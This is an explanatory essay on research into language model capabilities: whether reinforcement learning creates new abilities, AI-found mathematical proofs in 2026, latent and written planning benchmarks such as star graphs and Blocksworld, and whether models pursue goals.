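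Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, took the objection further. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. On this stricter measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model even at 1,024 attempts. So guessing probably explains some of the base models' gains in mathematics when they are given many attempts, though it can't explain the programming results.

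### Gains beyond the base model

The training runs that Yue and colleagues studied were also small by the standards of the leading laboratories. One programming model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. The researchers left open whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass the base model it started from.

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training it for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They also took steps to keep it from settling too early on a few habits. The starting model failed every attempt at some logic puzzles, and the trained model solved nearly all of those puzzles. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already good, and on some mathematics benchmarks the range of solvable problems stayed the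 same or narrowed, as in the earlier study.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names so that the model could not have met them in pretraining, and taught the model each one. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that required applying two functions in a row. The model gained a new general skill of chaining functions it already knew. It could combine pairs it had never seen together and handle longer chains than any in its training. Training it to imitate worked solutions to the same tasks did not have this effect.

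*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training stalls on tasks the model never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. The paper's remedy is a curriculum of problems that the model can sometimes solve. As the model gets better at those, it can then solve harder ones.

### When is an ability new?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because whether the base model could already solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly sampled tokens would produce the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They chose limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts, which are realistic but arbitrary.

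Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so its pass@k is only 0.1% even at 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. Training would then have produced a solution that the base model almost never reached, using only steps it could already do.

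Drawing out old abilities can therefore produce what anyone would call a new one, as long as the task consists of steps that the model can learn separately. It can't do this if the task requires a step that the model never takes. The evidence from small models fits this distinction fairly well. Reinforcement learning expands what they can do only a little on competition mathematics, where the problems are short and the base model already has the steps, and much more on chains of steps and unfamiliar puzzles.

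How useful an ability is also depends on whether attempts can be checked when the model is used. Without a check, a user can't pick out the correct attempt, so a model that is right once in a thousand attempts is useless, and making it right half the time is a large improvement.

### Do the returns run out?

Pretraining has a long record of scaling laws, and reinforcement learning has a shorter one. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (an hour's use of one AI chip) comparing training recipes. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve:

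R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing power spent on training, R₀ is the score at the start and A is the score at which the curve levels off. M is the computing power needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the climb is. If a model starts at 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model reaches 40% when C equals M, 56% when C is ten times M and 59.6% when C is a hundred times M. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve early in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours and successfully predicted the rest.

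This is the most literal capability ceiling in the research on language models, though it applies only to a particular model, recipe and set of problems. The share of problems solved can't exceed 100%, but the curve levels off below that, at A. Some changes to the recipe raised A, and so did using a bigger model. Other changes only made the model approach the same A faster. A laboratory whose curve is flattening therefore has a reason to change the recipe or improve the base model instead of paying to continue the same run.

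Toby Ord doubts that the returns from reinforcement learning can stay good for long. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats per token equals 2.8 bits, or about 56,000 bits over 20,000 tokens. An attempt of the same length in reinforcement learning yields at most one bit. Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

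In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that using about 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning improves a model as much as using 100 times as much for reasoning when the model is run. Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their costs, but once it costs about as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase is very expensive.

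Ord's arithmetic is sound, but some bits are more useful than others. Most of the 56,000 bits in an ordinary text concern things like which of two synonyms the writer chose, while the one bit from a test run concerns exactly what the developer wants to know. A laboratory also needs to find a solution only once, because it can then train other models on the text of the successful attempt, and they learn from every token. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek R1 beat its own base model at every number of attempts, including the large ones. Reinforcement learning may therefore be worthwhile even if it takes a lot of computation to discover something, provided later models can learn the discovery with far less.

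### Mathematics as a test of novelty

A model that solves a benchmark problem with a known answer could always have drawn on something similar in its training data, whereas the training data contains no solution to an open problem for it to copy. Mathematics also has proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, leaving little room to dispute whether a proof works.

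In March 2025, *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) made the claim that this evidence tests best. It argued that a language model is good at individual tasks scattered across all fields, rather than good at some fields and bad at others. These are the tasks whose solutions are in its training data, and tasks very similar to them. Ruthenis argued that people think models generalise further because they have a poor idea of what the training data contains. Ruthenis expected that longer chains of thought would not lead to mathematics "being solved", but said that if it were solved, the rest of the forecast might be invalid too.

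The following January, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind made a different argument in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). The paper distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction finds patterns in examples, deduction works out what follows from assumptions, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy grants that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but argues that it lacks a mechanism for abduction. The framework comes from a letter by Albert Einstein. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that the letter describes discovery as a cycle. Experience prompts an intuitive leap to axioms, the unproved assumptions of a theory, and people then use logic to derive consequences they can test.

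Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly all the measurements available before Einstein. As Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* describes the argument, a system that minimised prediction error would therefore have gained little by replacing it. The known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was tiny, and a small correction to Newton's formula could have accounted for it. Einstein instead replaced the theory's basic concepts, although very little data required him to.

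Ruthenis's claim predicts that models will fail at open problems unless a near copy of the solution already exists. Under Zahavy's claim, models could still find many new proofs, as long as people supply the questions and concepts.

### What AI proved in 2026

In mid-2025, headlines reported that AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. In 2026, an AI model settled a question posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine, this was the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

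In July, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with AI for a weekend and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial transformations can be undone by another polynomial transformation. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model, Astra. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that all the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of its public model, Sol. The Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, which carries a million-dollar prize, followed in September.

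On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For each result, the model used the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing power. It worked mostly from a single prompt, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, so for most of these problems a person supplied little more than the question.

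Three of the results show how far the work went beyond copying:

- The Riemann zeta function is a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the zeros in question on the centre line of a vertical strip. Nobody had been able to exclude them from more than a thinning sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of the strip, in a paper of 199 pages. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this a result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH."
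- Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck on one step, a way to define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula. The model proved that there is no such algorithm without taking that step.
- Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about n³ operations by the school method, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's model got it down to 2.25. In November OpenAI followed with a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that repeated the consensus would have been wrong.

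On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with an internal version of Claude. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge says that he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. thezvi notes that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

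A list of successes can mislead because it leaves out the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems in October and got results on roughly 9% of them. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company did not say which problems the model failed to solve. A fixed list chosen by someone else gives a more sober picture. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of Erdős's open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI models $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

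*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best answer to the worry about selection. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the past six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. No AI company chose this list, and mathematicians had tried hard to solve the problems at the top of it.

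The same count weakens another explanation, that AI succeeds mostly by searching for counterexamples. Trying an enormous number of cases can produce a counterexample, while a general proof has to cover every case. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results from the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release.

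### What the proofs refute

Ruthenis's claim, taken literally, is now false. Neither the solution to the Riemann hypothesis nor anything close to it was in anyone's training data, or some mathematician would have noticed it in the past 167 years. The proofs arguably recombine known techniques, as most human proofs do. Leech and colleagues quote one such verdict on the zeta function paper, which describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But if "near the training data" includes every result reachable by a long and ingenious combination of published ideas, it covers most of mathematics and no longer describes a narrow limit.

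The proofs also show that pass@k experiments are a poor guide to the limits of current systems. If a proof required 1,000 correct choices in a row and a base model made each one correctly 90% of the time, it would succeed about once in 10^46 attempts. At 99.9% per choice, it would succeed in about 37% of attempts. No one will ever check whether a base model could have produced the Navier–Stokes proof with enough attempts, and the answer would have no practical meaning.

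The results do not show that reinforcement learning alone produced the gains, because the base models also improved sharply in 2026 and OpenAI has not released versions that would separate the two effects. They are evidence against the claim that a system combining pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning is limited to known solutions.

### New concepts are a separate question

People had formulated all of these problems before the models worked on them. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians developed the definitions around it. Zahavy had already granted that AI would soon be good at deduction, so a large number of proofs is roughly what we should expect if his argument is right.

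In mathematics, inventing the concepts can be harder than proving the theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. A mathematician writing in Nautilus makes a similar point about compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. Its inventors had to ask the right question before there was anything to prove, and the writer thinks current AI most likely would not have done this alone. This is an expert's guess, and recent expert guesses about AI and mathematics have been unreliable.

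Proving and inventing also overlap more than Zahavy's three categories imply. A hard proof usually requires someone to invent new intermediate objects. The zeta function paper, for example, includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers without certain factors. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" and has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with those ideas once they understood them. These ideas are leaps, though small ones compared with relativity.

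Mathematicians disagree about how much of this is visible in the proofs. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on a Guardian article, says that Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks the ideas are buried in the AI proofs she has examined. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two of Alpöge's results. The Jacobian counterexample showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem wrongly, and they quickly understood it. The second result, a month later, was an enormous advance on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with a special symmetry, but it gave no clue to how anyone might have found it. Kra's complaint is more about explanation than invention, since a proof can contain an idea that is hard to see. Still, mathematicians can't build on a concept they can't find in 17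 million lines of code.

Reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect invention to lag. A proof checker can reward a correct proof within minutes, but nothing can reward a good definition that quickly, because its value lies in the work people do with it over the following decades. Developers might find a substitute, such as rewarding definitions that shorten many other proofs. That would let a computer check part of the problem, though a definition that shortens old proofs does not always open a new field.

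A direct test of Zahavy's argument would be to train a model only on text from before 1915 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Today's models need far more text than exists from that period, so a failure would be hard to interpret. It would be more practical to watch whether mathematicians and physicists adopt concepts that an AI introduced without being asked.

Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond fields where checking is easy, and that prediction has not been refuted either. Results in mathematics can't test it, because no field is easier to check. The evidence has to come from open-ended work, where success depends on judgment and no program can mark the result.

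## Can language models plan?

Open-ended work usually takes planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal and working out where the later ones lead before taking the first. A language model can do this inside a forward pass, before it outputs a token. This is called latent planning, and it produces no text. The model can also plan in its chain of thought, where it can list steps, check them and start again. People who say that language models can't plan may mean either kind, and the evidence on the two is very different.

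### Why one forward pass is not enough

Within each layer, a network processes all the tokens of its prompt at once. This allows an enormous amount of computation, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. A network with 60 layers can therefore perform about 60 sequential steps per token, however wide the layers are.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, and the prompt lists 1,000 swaps of two cups. Following the swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs to leave 500 moves, combines those to leave 250, and finishes after ten rounds. Ten rounds might fit into the layers of a large network. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the layers can carry out.

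Writing down the ball's position after each swap solves the problem. The model then has to compute only one swap per token, because the previous position is already in the text.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of simple logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote. If the transformer first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, roughly because each token can record the output of one gate. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks like the cups. The models needed only a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but without one they needed many layers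 or failed.

How much a model writes before answering also affects what it can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what different amounts of writing add, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys the results for models that can write without limit.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then compute |
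|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to the logarithm of the input's length | Slightly more |
| In proportion to the input's length | Also anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise |
| A polynomial in the input's length | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

These theorems assume that the network has limited numerical precision and that its depth stays fixed as the input grows without limit. Some also rely on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe. For example, *Let Me Think!* (2025) presents its result as evidence, not proof, that a transformer without a chain of thought can't tell in general whether a route connects two points in a network.

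The theorems also have little bearing on problems of a realistic size. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that the number of layers needed for such route-finding grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size, using the same doubling trick as with the cups. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer with d layers and a slightly unusual form of attention can handle any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points. With 60 layers that is about a million points, but real models fail on graphs with 13.

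Such a theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that training finds a correct method for this problem, but only with the right data.

Theoretical limits on written plans are just as loose. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, calculates a limit of 89 steps for a 32-layer transformer rearranging four toy blocks. The longest plans that models managed averaged 1.4 to 1.8 steps. Guo attributes part of this fiftyfold gap to factors such as training data and the way text is split into tokens, but can't fully explain the rest.

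### A puzzle that requires looking ahead

Measuring latent planning requires a task that a model can't solve by looking only at the next step. The star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, is about as simple as such a task can be. Several branches of equal length extend from a central point, and the model has to pick the one that leads to a given target.

Suppose the centre is point 7 and the branches are 7–2–9–4, 7–6–1–8 and 7–3–5–0. The model sees only the nine connections, in random order:

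1–8, 7–3, 2–9, 5–0, 7–6, 9–4, 7–2, 3–5, 6–1

The model must find a path from 7 to the target, 8, and immediately output the first point along it. The candidates are 2, 3 and 6, and nothing near the centre distinguishes them. The efficient method is to work backwards from the target. Point 8 connects to 1, 1 to 6, and 6 to 7, so the answer is 6. This counts as a three-step plan. Longer branches make the plan deeper, but the model only has to repeat the same operation.

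Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, gave this puzzle to models ranging from a tiny eight-layer transformer to GPT-5.4, with written reasoning switched off. They trained each model except GPT-5.4 on branches of a single length and corrected it only on the final answer. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train GPT-5.4, so they prompted it with either the question alone or the question and some solved examples.

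| Model | How it learned the task | Deepest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Question only | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The last column is a generous measure because it gives the greatest depth at which a model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. With six steps and ten branches, for instance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly about 42% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

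Even so, this is very little progress for such an increase in scale. Fine-tuned GPT-4o got only two steps further than a network small enough to train on a single chip. Larger models did handle many branches much better, so scale helped more with breadth than with depth. Graph size wasn't the obstacle, since GPT-4o failed on a graph of only 13 points, with two branches of six steps, but solved larger graphs with shorter branches.

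### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Xu and colleagues also tried versions of the tiny transformer with 16 and 32 layers, and these still stopped at three steps, so the limit was not due to a lack of layers. In earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass. The training data mixed short and long problems, so the models could learn the short ones first and then extend the method.

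Without the short problems, a model has to find the whole strategy at once. If it correctly traces four steps of a six-step path and then stops, it gets no more credit than if it had guessed, so training cannot build on partial success. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when every attempt fails.

The training records fit this explanation. The models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. After that, a model either jumped almost at once to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the tiny transformer failed, it memorised its training graphs instead.

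A model that had discovered the strategy could use it on deeper problems than those it had trained on. After training only on five-step graphs, GPT-4o beat chance at eight steps. But models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on six, seven or eight steps learned nothing useful.

Execution has a limit as well. When paths were too long for them, the fine-tuned models often named a point on the correct branch but too far out, like answering 1 instead of 6 in the example above. These answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model was evidently working back from the target and stopping too early.

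When Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the path from the target back to the centre, the models learned to solve twenty-step graphs, the deepest tested, in only 20 training updates. This comparison changes two things, because the models could write out steps and were also trained on which steps to write. It shows that the task is easy for a model that has been taught the method, but not how quickly a model would invent the method if it were only allowed to write.

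The order in which a model writes also affects how well it plans. A diffusion language model starts from blanked-out text and can fill in the tokens in any order. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that on path-finding in graphs with five branches, left-to-right models stayed at about 20% accuracy, which is chance. Diffusion models could learn to fill in the path from the target end, though in some training runs they never did. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from having to choose the first step before working out the rest of the path.

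The seven-step result does not establish a fixed limit, because GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs, GPT-5.4 had no training on the task, and stronger models have come out since. But it is a plausible example of an ability that improves very slowly while others improve quickly. It may also be good for safety, as Xu and colleagues point out, because a model that has to write down its complicated plans is easier to monitor.

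### Plans for a single word

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) seems from its title to have found the opposite. Hanna and Ameisen searched Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept. Under their strict test for planning, a feature that stands for a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

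Hanna and Ameisen had models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to select "accountant" before it can choose between "a" and "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it belonged, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched such features off, models made more mistakes with "an". When they amplified the features in models that had failed, those models improved sharply.

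The Qwen3 models' plans were much weaker for rhyming couplets. Earlier work had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", activated a feature for "rabbit" and built its next line to lead up to that word. The Qwen3 models mostly wrote the second line without planning for the rhyme, which they looked up near the end of the line. Even the largest rarely planned several tokens ahead.

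The two studies don't conflict. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming is a one-step plan, and English text gives a model many chances to learn it. The star graph requires a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, and training on ordinary text rarely rewards a model for completing such a chain without writing out the steps. Hanna and Ameisen also think that models learn to plan one common task at a time, not as a general skill. If so, larger models would make short plans in more situations while the depth of their plans grew slowly, which is roughly what the two studies found.

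Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies the right word and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistake, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

### Blocksworld and the Apple puzzles

Latent planning matters less for agents than these results might suggest, because agents can write down their plans. The agent that fixed the billing bug, for example, wrote some reasoning before each action, and it never had to choose a whole sequence of edits in one token. But for several years language models also failed at written planning, on puzzles a child could solve.

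The best-known test of planning is Blocksworld, which AI researchers have used since the 1970s. The planner has to rearrange towers of blocks on a table into a given pattern, moving one block at a time and only blocks with nothing on top of them. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved only about a third of small Blocksworld problems, and very few when they replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones. They concluded that the models they tested were retrieving roughly suitable plans from memory instead of working out what each move would do. The following year, Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a much-cited paper that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other programs plan.

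Reasoning models did better. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, tested them on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 15 take 32,767. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy reached zero. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped, which suggests that they had trouble executing a strategy as well as discovering one.

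The most widely read reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the full list of moves for the largest towers was longer than the models were allowed to write. Models did well when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves.

These objections are right about the largest puzzles, but they don't explain everything. A list of 1,023 moves fits within the limit, and models also failed at small river crossings that do have a solution. The Hanoi test is still an odd measure of planning. Anyone who knows the algorithm has nothing left to plan, and the test becomes one of copying out a routine a thousand times without a slip. (Errors that accumulate over long tasks are a real problem for agents, in much less artificial work than this.)

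### Optimal plans, then collapse

Written planning has improved greatly since then. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that by late 2025 GPT-5 matched LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard tests. The best language models solved Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and some of their valid plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

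Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, then asked how good the plans were. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules, one solved example and a scrambled list of which block stands on which. They designed the main problems so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

C = 2 × (blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

Each covering block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each goal block after the first also takes two, one to pick it up and one to stack it. The simplest problem in the hardest series has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks cover one and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

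The series had 33 problems, with increasing numbers of towers and goal blocks, and taller towers. LAMA, given 60 seconds per problem, solved the first seven, but its plan for the seventh was already longer than necessary. Gemini solved the first 15 with the shortest possible plans, the longest of which had 422 actions. It failed the 16th problem, solved the 17th, which takes 536 actions, and failed the remaining 16.

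In a series of problems with one goal block buried in very tall towers, Gemini's longest valid plan had 619 steps, again the fewest possible. On some of the tallest towers, it produced only a fragment of a plan, such as 55 steps where 1,321 were needed.

The plans were not always so good. In a series with many goal blocks, 9 of the 14 valid plans were the shortest possible, and one took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. When two goal blocks shared each tower, so that Gemini couldn't deal with the towers one by one, it solved 18 of 50 problems, only 5 of them optimally.

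Gemini's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, at about 47 tokens per step. This suggests that it was working through the moves one at a time, as the theory of chain of thought predicts. The failures clustered among the longest reasoning traces, so Bohnet and colleagues suspect a limit on how much the model can generate. But such a limit can't fully explain the failures. When they restated the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or towers, Gemini failed some easy problems but solved a 1,284-step problem that it had failed in block form. Its success with the graphs also makes it unlikely that it was just recalling Blocksworld solutions from its training data.

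These results contradict the strongest claim in Guo's thesis, that a transformer's size alone sets the number of reasoning steps beyond which accuracy collapses, however it is trained. Guo measured this limit at 19 to 30 steps in twelve models with up to 13 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to it, 2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(width). Even for a network with 200 layers and a width of 50,000, the formula gives only about 48 steps. The 619 steps in the tower task are more than ten times as many, though the comparison is rough because clearing a tower is more repetitive than Guo's arithmetic and proofs.

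Most of these problems split into separate towers, and a short program written for this puzzle could solve them at any size. Gemini noticed that structure without being told about it, which is a useful part of planning but doesn't show that it searches better than LAMA. LAMA is a general-purpose program that explores possible sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows very quickly as blocks are added. Gemini was also given the complete rules and an exact goal. An agent in an unfamiliar field has neither and has to predict for itself what its actions will do, which is why some researchers want to build planning around a world model.

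### Planning may be two abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how models could plan hundreds of moves and still do badly on some planning tests. The study tested models from three families on 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. Some ask which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others ask whether a situation could ever arise, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

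Huang and colleagues then borrowed a method from educational testing, which infers hidden abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version that best balanced fit and simplicity has two abilities, and a model needs both:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on them, and σ turns the difference between each ability and the demand on it into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 95% and 10%, the model answers correctly only 9.5% of the time.

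Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which means working out what can be done now and what would follow, from structural enumeration, which means surveying everything that could happen. Operational reasoning improved with model size and with a chain of thought, while structural enumeration barely changed. The hardest questions asked which actions could ever become possible, and models answered them correctly about 3% of the time. They did far better when they only had to judge a suggested answer.

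An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B suggests that part of the difficulty lies in describing the problem correctly. On questions about whether a situation could arise, the model scored 57% with a chain of thought and 70% when given a complete list of the reachable situations. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored 35%, mostly because its code described the problem wrongly. When the program produced a correct list, the model's answer was always right.

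This fits well with the Blocksworld results, since Gemini could solve most of those problems by following each tower and simulating the moves, without considering every possible arrangement. It also explains how models can improve on one planning test without improving on another.

The statistical case for exactly two abilities is modest. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised the accuracy of predictions about unseen answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. More importantly, none of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently. The 2026 proofs on Hilbert's tenth problem and the limit of matrix multiplication give good reason to think that they do, because both establish what no method can do. Producing such proofs requires reasoning about infinitely many possibilities without listing them, which is a different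 task from enumerating the states of a puzzle. But a system that can produce them is unlikely to be as limited as a 27-billion-parameter model at working out what can never happen.

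## Do language models pursue goals of their own?

In all these planning tests, researchers told the model what to achieve. Some critics think that language models have no goals at all, which they consider a deeper problem than weak planning.

### The case that they have none

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued from three premises that large language models are the wrong starting point for AI:

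- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so a system without goals isn't intelligent.
- A goal has to aim at changing the world. A model that predicts text has no influence on the text it predicts, so prediction isn't a goal.
- Without a goal, nothing a model says is right or wrong, so nothing that happens afterwards can correct it.

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis defines agency as staying on target even after a task has become very complicated in terms of the templates the model memorised. Ruthenis thought models in early 2025 were as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been. Software agents broke down once a codebase got complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops. Ruthenis also argued that if models had even rudimentary agency, the crudest agent programs of early 2023 would have brought it out.

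### Prediction and outcomes

When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was itself the goal, Sutton replied, "It doesn't change the world." He is right about pretraining, since the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, when a model tries to fix the billing bug, its edits change the code, the tests pass or fail, and the result changes the model's weights. Sutton defines the right thing to do as whatever gets reward, so by his definition this training has right and wrong actions.

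Patel made a similar point about the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. He objected that mathematics is mostly calculation, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience. But here he is arguing about which fields suit the training, and no longer that language models can't have goals. Software falls between mathematics and the physical world, because often the only way to tell whether a change to a large program will work is to run it.

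The premise about correction is stronger. Sutton argues that a model is never really surprised, because an unexpected event doesn't change its weights. The failing test changed the billing agent's next edit but not its weights. Whether a change in the prompt is enough matters for continual learning, but a model could have a goal either way. Sutton still wants agents that learn continually, but Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he now credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

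### What the 2023 agents showed

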